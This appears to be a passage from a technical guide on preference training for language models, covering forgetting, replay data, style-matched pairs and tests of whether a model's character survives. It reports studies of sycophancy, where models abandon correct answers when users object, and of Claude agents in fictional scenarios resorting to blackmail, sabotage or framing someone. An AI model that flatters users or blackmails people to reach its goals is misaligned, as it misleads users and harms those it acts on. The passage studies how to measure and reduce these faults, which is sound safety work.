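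Yuan also did not run a control without the SFT term. That term trained the model to reproduce the chosen responses, more than two thirds of which were long analyses, so it could have caused some of the damage. The study covers only one small model and pairs that are easy to tell apart. It trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, and adjusted only 0.03% of the parameters, so training all of them could do more harm or less.

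In the json result, the model lost 45 answers across the eight seeds that it had previously got right. In 35 of them it chose the right tool but gave the wrong company ticker, in 7 it chose the wrong tool, and in 3 it broke the format. The tool-calling pairs had identical arguments on both sides, so they contrasted only tool names. Pairs therefore seem to best protect the part of an answer in which their two responses differ.

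### When one preference stage follows another

A new round of preference training can also weaken preferences the model learned earlier. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another, using four datasets and both orders. The table shows the share of held-out pairs on which the model favours the chosen response more than the original model did. The original model is at 50% by definition.

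| Dataset and order | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 45.3% | 83.9% |
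| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 51.4% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 73.5% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 87.9% |

The results depended heavily on the type of preference. In HH-RLHF, training on either objective pushed the other below its starting point, so a second stage undid part of the first. In UltraFeedback, the two objectives reward similar responses, and training on either improved both. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness is such a consistent signal that later helpfulness training didn't weaken it, but helpfulness lost 10 points when harmlessness training followed it.

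Average margins can hide these losses. In that last case, the average margin on helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during the second stage, even though the share of pairs with margins above the original model's fell. A minority of pairs must have gained a lot while many others declined. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in HH-RLHF, the pairs the model had been most confident about lost the most.

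The study tested for direct conflict between the objectives by comparing their gradients, which were almost at right angles in every run. A developer can't rely on this comparison to predict which preferences will suffer.

Reversing the order of the objectives changed the final model's result on each objective by at most 3.8 points, and often by less than 2. Each result comes from one training run and about 400 to 1,000 pairs, so much of this difference could be chance. Putting harmlessness first gave slightly better results on both objectives in both safety datasets, but the evidence for any general rule is weak. Whether the objectives are compatible matters more than their order.

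The experiments didn't include training on both objectives at once. The best evidence for mixing comes from SFT. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and coding. They then trained fresh copies of the starting models on these answers, once in their original order and once shuffled.

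Forgetting was measured as each test question's best success rate at any checkpoint minus its final success rate. The average loss was 4.7 to 12.4 points with the original order and 2.8 to 7.2 points after shuffling, and shuffling reduced it in all six settings. Final accuracy was higher with shuffled data in four of the six. The data were identical, so the order alone caused the difference. A developer who has all the preference pairs from the start should probably shuffle them together, unless a later objective depends on the model having already learned an earlier objective.

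### Replaying what the model should keep

When the earlier training has already happened, developers can *replay* some of its data by mixing it into the new training. Shen and colleagues tried this on the runs that kept the original order, adding an equal number of earlier successful answers to each batch. In all six settings, forgetting fell by 0.8 to 6.9 points, and the share of questions that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in three settings and fell in three, so replay preserved rare successes more reliably than it improved typical answers.

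Replay in RLHF goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. RLHF had lowered its scores on several public language benchmarks, and OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text into the updates. This added a term to the RLHF objective:

γ · average log π(t)

where t is a text from the pretraining data and γ sets the strength of the term. Unlike the KL penalty, it covers knowledge that the RLHF prompts never touch. But it pulls the policy towards pretraining text, not towards the reference model. It can protect general knowledge and languages, but it gives no direct protection to a conversational style or a tool-calling format that the model learned later. For those, developers need to replay SFT examples or the reference model's own responses.

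Replay doesn't have to slow learning of the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mixed general web text into training on specialised data while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Matching the best mix without replay would have taken 1.87 times as much specialised data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. The web text contained almost no code, which may be why code benefited least. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay also prevented the forgetting that a high learning rate otherwise causes, so models could be fine-tuned at that rate and reach the target loss sooner.

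The replayed data must represent what the model should keep. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a method for continued pretraining, automatically chooses how much to replay and which examples to use, but it still needs a pool of examples that covers the relevant abilities. Developers who start from an open-weight model often lack its original training data. The study had this problem with Qwen and replayed another company's corpus instead. This still reduced forgetting substantially, but loss on the replayed text then predicted forgetting on actual tasks less accurately.

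A small share of replay can also fail to protect capabilities. Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic texts about a collection of stories, with 10% replay, and the model's score on school mathematics (GSM8K) fell from 75.6% to 53.1%. The preference stage that followed did far less harm. General preference pairs made up nearly half of its data, and the average over six benchmarks fell by 0.8 points. In a second experiment, general pairs made up only about a tenth of the preference data, and the average fell by 1.3 points.

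The second preference stage also had more than four times as many steps and twice the learning rate, so this isn't a clean test of replay. Other preference losses with the same replay caused similarly small drops. No comparison isolates the effect of replaying preference pairs, so the evidence doesn't support a specific share. Half is a cautious starting point, and a developer can lower it if tests show that the abilities survive.

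### Pairs for formats at risk

Developers can write new preference pairs to protect abilities that depend on an exact format. In a pair for Yuan's router task, the chosen response would be the correct label, and the rejected response could be a wrong label, an invented label, or a correct answer inside a paragraph. Each type of rejected response protects against a different error, and the json result suggests that a mix is better than one type. If the concern is wrong arguments, some pairs need to differ in their arguments.

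Two such short responses can be very similar, which raises the risk that training lowers the probability of both. Adding plain SFT examples of the format avoids this risk. Nobody has tested whether format pairs would have preserved performance on the router task, so a developer should compare runs with and without them.

### Matching the style of the two responses

Preference pairs can also damage an ability when their responses differ in ways the developer didn't intend. The most fully tested remedy is Yamamoto and Kawahara's style-debiased DPO, which flips the labels on pairs that differ only in style. If a share p of the pairs differ in factual content, each flipped pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p).

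They tested it on questions about stories and on facts that change over time (AToKE). The table shows accuracy before and after preference training.

| Test and model | Before | Plain DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Llama-3-8B | 56.2% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Changing facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Changing facts, Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Changing facts, Gemma4-E2B | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

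The results on changing facts are convincing because the pattern recurs in three model families, although each was run with only one seed. Plain DPO did the most damage to Llama and Qwen, whose rejected answers were usually correct, and little to Gemma, whose rejected answers were mostly wrong. The gain on the story questions is less certain, because final accuracy averaged 56.8% over three seeds, barely above the starting point.

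Discarding the pairs that differ only in style worked less well, because the remaining pairs still contrast the two styles and so still teach that contrast. On the story questions, plain DPO on the factual pairs alone ended at 55.6%. SamPO, which corrects only for length, reached 57.3%, so length accounted for part of the problem.

However, style-debiased DPO did not preserve the model's style. Average answers to the story questions grew from 28 words to 382, and 14% of them repeated a sentence until they hit the length limit. Flipping most of the labels taught the model to favour its own long answers over the short reference ones. In early runs it also taught the model not to stop, since every reference answer ended with the same closing text and an end marker. Yamamoto and Kawahara removed the end marker from the loss, which reduced but didn't eliminate the repetition.

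The cancellation also assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. The data mixed multiple-choice and free-text answers, which differ in style, but the share of factual differences happened to be almost equal in the two formats (33.4% and 33.6%), so the style pushes cancelled within each. If one format had mostly factual differences and the other mostly stylistic ones, a single weight would leave a style push in both.

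*Tie training*, an alternative the paper discusses but doesn't test, adds pairs that differ only in style and labels them at random. This weakens the training pressure on style without cancelling it, but doesn't require the style difference to be the same in every pair. Developers creating new pairs can avoid the problem more simply by having the same model write both responses.

### What open recipes include

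Published training recipes show how developers combine pairs in practice. The Allen Institute for AI released its preference data for Tülu 3, a family of models from 2024, and for its successor Olmo 3. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 data consist of

- 125,000 pairs that use a simple rule, preferring a stronger model's response to a weaker model's, without a judge,
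- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, with responses from a pool of 23 open models,
- 10,000 pairs of conversations with several turns.

Multi-turn conversations make up about 4% of the mix. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that combining the two main sources worked better than using either alone, and that a strong contrast between the responses in each pair was critical. Using better models to write the responses did not help until the developers also increased the contrast. High-contrast pairs probably also move the model further from its starting point, so a developer who mainly wants to preserve a model shouldn't copy the recipe unchanged.

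Olmo 3's developers also found that different abilities peaked at different amounts of preference data, so any single stopping point leaves some abilities past their best. They also limited the length bias in the preference pairs, which lowered benchmark scores right after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Choosing a data mix by its scores right after preference training can therefore rule out one that would have produced a better final model.

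More data isn't always needed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) labelled every pair in five public datasets by prompt quality, prompt difficulty, task type and response reward, then used the labels to select a new dataset, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 preference data and gave better scores across 14 benchmarks and eight models. The best composition again depended on the task. These studies measure benchmark scores, not distance from the starting model, so they can help in covering a range of tasks but not in setting a limit on drift.

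### Testing for preservation

A developer could combine these measures as follows:

1. Before training, list the abilities and output formats that matter, and set the largest acceptable loss for each.
2. Check which of them the pairs cover. A pair about tool calls covers tool names only if its two responses have different tool names.
3. Test the reference model on each ability, and read some of the answers marked wrong to make sure the scoring is sensible.
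4. Add replay data or new pairs for the abilities that the preference data leave out.
5. Train with and without the additions, keeping the number of original preference pairs the same, and use several seeds.
6. Test at several points during training, and again after any later stage. Use the numerical precision that the finished model will use, since Yuan's margins differed by a factor of more than two between 4-bit and 16-bit weights.

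Finding no significant loss doesn't prove that an ability survived, because the test may have been too small to detect a loss. Yuan used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is small. The developer sets a tolerance, such as 5 points either way, and calls the ability preserved only if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within it. If the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance, the loss is unacceptable. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. On the json task, the interval ran from −5.3 to −2.0 points, so some loss was almost certain, but the test was inconclusive because the loss could have been more than 5 points.

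The number of seeds strongly affects what such a test can show. The extraction results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation and a tolerance of 5 points, the requirements are:

| Seeds | Half-width of the 90% interval | Largest average loss that still counts as preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 points | none |
| 3 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
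| 8 | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |

Two seeds are too few to show that a capability survived, even if the average change is exactly zero. Router accuracy varied much more, with losses from 17 to 45 points, so even eight seeds would be too few.

The number of test questions also limits precision. For the 1.3-point drop on GSM8K that Song and colleagues measured after DPO, the 90% interval is about −4.1 to +1.5 points, if the two scores are treated as independent. That is enough to show that the score fell by less than 5 points, but not that it fell by less than 2. The result also comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show what the same pairs would do with another seed. For a large model that a developer can afford to train only once, this is often the best available evidence. More test questions can narrow the interval for that model, and training smaller models with several seeds can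 indicate roughly how much the results would vary.

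## Checking that character survives, and choosing pairs that shape it

A model can keep every ability a developer tests for and still change in character, for example by flattering users more or giving way as soon as they object. Tests with right answers mostly miss such changes, so character needs its own tests. Choosing preference pairs that protect character is also difficult, because pairs that look neutral individually can shift a trait when there are enough of them.

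### What character means in a test

A trait belongs to a model's *character* only if it holds across unrelated prompts. Developers can measure a trait as a rate, such as the share of correct answers that the model abandons when a user objects. A rise in sarcastic replies from 1% to 5% across recipes, tax questions and bug reports is a change of character, though a single sarcastic reply is only weak evidence of one.

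Character can change while the content of an answer stays the same. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which several versions of Llama-3.1-8B are asked where to buy steroids. All of them refuse, so a test of refusal rates would give them the same score. But the original just says it can't help, a caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, and a sarcastic one jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

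KL divergence is a poor guide to character, as some simple cases show.

| Change in the policy | Reverse KL per response |
|---|---|
| Gives way to an objection 32% of the time instead of 12% | 0.14 nats |
| Picks the warmer of two words 60% of the time instead of 50%, at 40 points in a response | 0.81 nats |
| Opens every response with "Certainly!" instead of one in a thousand | 6.9 nats |

The first figure is the smallest KL that could produce the change. If only one conversation in twenty contains an objection, the first change adds 0.007 nats to the average KL. The second change shifts the wording slightly throughout, so a response has 24 warm words instead of 20. Few readers would notice this in one answer, but over many conversations the model would seem friendlier. The earlier "Certainly!" habit produces about 50 times as much KL as the first change and may leave the character intact.

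### Agreement in human preference labels

Researchers have worked especially hard to find the origin of *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong. A common explanation is that people like agreement and reward it in their labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this with an account in which a reward model learns a general preference for agreement from the labels and policy training then strengthens it.

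In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the labels contain such a preference. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction. A language model first rated how well supported each claim was, then placed the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 responses.

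They applied it to three sets of human preferences. Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, users of a public website voted in Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries labelled Community Alignment. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is more agreeable, minus the share in which it is less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
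| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

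Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because it concerns true claims. The clearest problem is in Chatbot Arena, where voters often favoured the more validating response to a mistaken moral judgement or an unfair account of another person. No simple filter would work for all three datasets, because when more was at stake for the user, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

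Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that people's labels teach flattery. But a weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect at low β. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response wins 59% of the comparisons in which the two differ. If agreeableness were the only feature a model could learn from those pairs, the DPO target at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of an agreeable response by about 35. This calculation is only illustrative, because real pairs also differ in many other ways that help explain the labels.

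They recommend auditing preference data by type of claim, reweighting it, and recruiting more representative annotators. But they didn't train a model on the preference data, so they don't know how much sycophancy each measure would prevent.

### Traits that pass from the models that write the pairs

An audit of this kind can also miss the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces a large rise in sycophancy to pairs that contain almost no sycophancy. The test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an angry demand for a correction, and the test measures how often the model switches to a wrong answer. Olmo-3-7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after later reinforcement learning.

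Nothing in the 260,000 pairs openly teaches this. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of them, and is usually just asking the model to add something it missed. About 6% of the chosen responses agree with a stance the user has taken, as do about 6% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorses a false premise, it is the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

The trait came from the models that wrote the responses. In the pairs made without a judge, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Larger models often give way more readily in this test, and Qwen3-32B does so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. After training on these pairs alone, the model gave way 35% of the time. With the labels reversed, it did so 0.6% of the time, far below the starting model's rate.

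The study repeated this with 15 pairs of models as writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The reweighting formula for DPO is consistent with this result, but it covers only responses that occur in the data, and sycophancy hardly occurs there. The trained model must have picked it up along with other features of the larger model's writing, which the study doesn't identify.

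Six other preference losses, including IPO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO. In the experiments on forgetting, SFT on outside text was among the most damaging options, so a method that erodes old skills more can still change a particular trait less.

Changing the writers, the models that produce the responses, worked better than looking for bad pairs. The judged pairs in the Olmo 3 data, which many models wrote, raised sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which also came from a judged pool, slightly lowered it. When the researchers kept the Tülu 3 prompts but had the two Qwen models write new responses, sycophancy more than doubled. A developer can measure a trait in candidate writers before generating any pairs and choose writers with similar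 rates of it. As with style, having one model write both responses should largely remove this source of drift. The evidence covers only student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy, so other traits may behave differently.

### Traits that pass from a judge

A judge contributes no text of its own, but its preferences can still shape the policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded agreement. Those for supportiveness favoured responses that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

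They then trained Llama-3.2-3B for 1,000 steps with a judge that followed each set of instructions, and again with a judge told to favour the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, compared with 37.9% with neutral instructions. It was higher in the first group for all 20 values, by 6 percentage points for supportiveness, and the difference was still growing when training stopped.

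The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also used no preference pairs, but a judge could just as easily use the same instructions to label them. Checking a judge's instructions for phrases that reward agreement takes a few minutes and is worth doing before the judge labels 100,000 pairs.

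### Screening pairs by a model's activations

Since the text of a pair can look neutral, researchers have tried to detect traits in a model's *activations*, the vectors it computes as it reads or writes. The best-known tool is the *persona vector*, which came from Anthropic in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to build one from nothing more than a description of the trait:

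persona vector = average activation over responses that show the trait − average activation over responses that suppress it

Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor a model or screen training data by flagging responses whose activations lie far along the vector. In *preventative training*, they add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the data put less pressure on the model's weights to move in that direction.

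For preference pairs, the natural quantity to screen is the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected responses. The study of the Olmo 3 pairs tested a similar method. It measured how the model's average activations on the sycophancy test changed during DPO, then scored each pair by how closely its chosen-minus-rejected difference matched the direction of that change. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs barely reduced sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different fault by 63%.

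Another method scored each pair by how much a system prompt describing the behaviour raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A model trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs was more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs, but by less than 3 points.

Both methods probably failed because nearly every pair carried a little of the sycophancy signal. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reach the full dataset's level of sycophancy, so a developer could discard 70% of the data at random without lowering it. Screening by activations is promising when a minority of pairs carry a trait, but when the trait comes from the contrast between two writers, a developer has to replace one of the writers.

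### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model is from its usual persona, instead of looking at one trait at a time. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a pirate and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main directions in which the roles differ.

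The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Fantastical characters are at one end, and evaluators and consultants are at the other. A model's default persona is almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default persona minus the average activation over the roles.

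Pushing a model's activations away from the default end of the axis made it more likely to claim another identity, and stronger pushes often led to a mystical, theatrical style. Lu and colleagues also use the axis to study what they call persona drift, which happens within a conversation while the weights stay fixed. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the default, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced harmful responses without lowering capability scores.

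The tests described here steer fixed models and don't include preference training. A developer could still run the same probes through the reference model and the policy and compare their positions on the axis. A large shift would be a useful warning, but a small one would not show that character survived, because a model can become more sycophantic while remaining very much an assistant. In Llama, "supportive" and "generous" are already among the traits closest to the default persona.

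### Pairs that build a character on purpose

Maiya and colleagues designed preference pairs to change a model's character. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a *constitution* of about ten first-person statements describing traits, such as a willingness to tease gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and wrote the chosen responses in character. The model in training wrote the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without the constitution. The prompts combined a general instruction dataset with new ones that brought out the traits.

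They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on these pairs with DPO at β = 0.1, adding a KL penalty and a small SFT term. They then used SFT on 12,000 texts in which each DPO-trained model described its own character or talked to a copy of itself. To test the result, they had the original model write the first answer in a conversation and the trained model write the next, and a classifier tried to recognise the persona in the second answer. Its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) for the three models rose from 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages.

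To see how far the change spread, they told each model to adopt one of two random traits without naming it, and had a judge guess its choice. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. Training raised the traits in the constitution and lowered opposing traits that the constitution never mentioned. The three models' rankings also became much more alike. Their average correlation was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" persona.

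This convergence suits a developer who wants a new character, but it should worry one who wants to add a single trait and keep the rest, because the models lost much of what had distinguished them. GLM 4.5 Air wrote all the chosen responses, so some of the convergence could come from its style rather than from the constitution. The experiment can't separate the two effects without a second teacher.

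The table gives scores for the two kindly personas on three of the five capability benchmarks.

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 45.9 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, "flourishing" | 42.9 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, "loving" | 45.4 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 54.7 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, "flourishing" | 47.9 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, "loving" | 47.4 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
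| Gemma-3-4B, original | 43.9 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Gemma, "flourishing" | 44.5 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Gemma, "loving" | 46.6 | 57.2 | 59.2 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on capabilities, except for a deliberately malicious persona, which lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.5 points. Most of their table roughly supports this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell by about 7 points, which is more than four standard errors. All five benchmarks score the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, so they wouldn't detect a model that had begun to write its answers in the wrong format.

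### Whether a trained character carries over

A trained character is useful only if it also appears in situations unlike the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied this with fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after SFT on different data.

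| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats that advise a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. These chats resembled the test least, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that was modelled on the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

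In further experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and gains of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked less well than the simple filter behind the 15% result, probably because the preference model was bad at evaluating conduct in such scenarios. A developer who labels character pairs with an ordinary reward model could have the same problem.

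These experiments used SFT and documents, not preference pairs. It seems reasonable to write chosen responses that give reasons and to include situations unlike those of greatest concern, but none of the experiments compared such pairs with pairs that only show good conduct.

Anthropic's researchers differ in how optimistic they are that alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in multi-turn audits,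 and in models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving general capability.

The two positions are compatible. The agents worked on faults that public benchmarks already measure, and the new tests looked for the same faults, but a whole character has to hold in situations nobody has listed. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike those scenarios. Success on the scenarios used for training is therefore poor evidence about character.

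### Running the check

Personality questionnaires can be a misleading way to check whether a model's character has changed. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on essays labelled with the writers' scores on five personality traits. For DPO, the rejected response was an essay by someone with a different profile. Fine-tuning made the models' questionnaire answers 15% to 33% less variable. But of the 32 possible combinations of high and low scores, no model reproduced more than three, and no model trained with DPO reproduced more than two, while guessing would get one right on average. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a questionnaire is measuring the intended character.

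It is better to test conduct directly:

1. List the traits to keep, their opposites, and a few that have no connection with the pairs. Set a tolerance for each.
2. Before training, fix a set of probes on subjects unlike those in the pairs. Include objections from users and conversations of several turns.
3. Give both models exactly the same context. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user placed before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini.
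4. Hide from the judges which model wrote which response, and present each comparison in both orders.
5. Use judges from several model families, and have people check a sample. A model that wrote or labelled the pairs shouldn't be the only judge, because it may favour its own style. GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge in the experiments by Maiya and colleagues.
6. If a trait has moved, measure it in the models that wrote the chosen and the rejected responses, and read the labelling instructions again.

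Detecting a slight shift in a trait requires many probes. For a trait with a rate near 12%, 100 probes give a 90% interval of about ±7.6 percentage points for the change, if the two models' results are treated as independent. With 1,000 probes, the interval is ±2.4 points. Testing many traits also produces false alarms: at this confidence level, about 15 of 150 unchanged traits will appear to have moved. A developer should therefore repeat the test on fresh probes before changing the data.

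## Testing the data mix against other controls on drift

When a trained policy has lost an ability or a trait, the developer can change the preference pairs, but it is often easier to raise β, shorten the run, or average the old and new weights. These methods also keep the model near its starting point, and none of them needs new labels. Choosing the data mix carefully is worthwhile only if it preserves more of the model's abilities and traits than these methods do for the same improvement.

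### How the other controls act

| Control | How it limits movement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher β in DPO | Shrinks the target shift of every pair | Leaves responses outside the pairs unconstrained |
| Explicit KL penalty | Penalises divergence on sampled responses | Covers only the prompts that supply the samples |
| SFT term on chosen responses | Keeps the chosen responses likely | Pulls the policy towards their author's style |
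| β set for each batch | Raises β when a batch has wide margins | Lowers β when a batch has narrow ones |
| Smaller learning rate, early stopping | Ends training before the pairs reach their targets | Also cuts short the wanted learning |
| Low-rank adapters | Confine weight changes to a few directions | Don't limit the size of the changes |
| Weight averaging | Moves the finished weights part of the way back | Shrinks wanted and unwanted changes alike |

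### Changing the objective

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for character in *Objective Matters*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K) with six training objectives, using the same problems, adapters and learning rate for each, and budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They then asked the models questions that probe for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and measured the probability of answers consistent with those traits. They call a lasting rise in this probability persona drift.

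| Objective | Training signal | Persona drift at 400,000–800,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Correct answers | Largest increase |
| Inoculation prompting | SFT, with half the prompts openly requesting a bad behaviour | Close to SFT |
| DPO | Preferred answers against rejected ones | Clear increase |
| Conditional fine-tuning | SFT with a control token, such as one for "safe" | Reduced but not eliminated |
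| ORPO | SFT plus a comparison with rejected answers | No significant change |
| KL-regularised tuning | Task loss plus a KL penalty | No significant change |

At smaller budgets, most changes were within the margin of error. Differences in resistance to jailbreak prompts also appeared mainly at large budgets. Scores for toxicity, gender bias and truthfulness stayed roughly level throughout, so the models did not get worse in every respect.

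Models trained with the stable objectives learned less. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO reached 60.0% on GSM8K, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, and KL-regularised tuning also made more modest gains. Some of ORPO's stability may therefore reflect weaker learning, even though the models were trained on the same amount of text.

There are other reasons for caution. The DPO and ORPO runs included unsafe responses on the rejected side, which the SFT run never saw. The DPO loss, as printed, uses the policy's probabilities but leaves out the reference model's, so the result may not apply to ordinary DPO. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, which makes the penalty's apparent success surprising. Every run used adapters. The probes covered only three unpleasant traits, so a model could pass them all and still have become more sycophantic.

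Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective and the amount of training matter more than the subject of the data. But the same objectives caused less persona drift when the training data were legal questions, so the data had some effect too.

### Changing β or adding a KL penalty

In the experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, the KL at the end of training clearly depended on β under all three losses they tried. But at the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones, and models trained with IPO generally drifted less than those trained with DPO. A developer therefore has to recalibrate β for each model and loss.

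This calibration can be cheap. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use an approximation that combines the two models' token scores before the softmax:

scores at β/λ ≈ λ · policy scores + (1 − λ) · reference scores

If a developer has trained a policy at β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.5 approximates a policy trained at β = 0.2. One training run can therefore give a rough preview of several values of β. The approximation assumes that the trained policy has reached the optimum for its own β, which rarely happens in practice.

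A high β can also preserve preferences that the developer wants to change. Yuan and colleagues found that even an already preference-trained reference model gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. With a high β, the policy may never reverse the order in those pairs.

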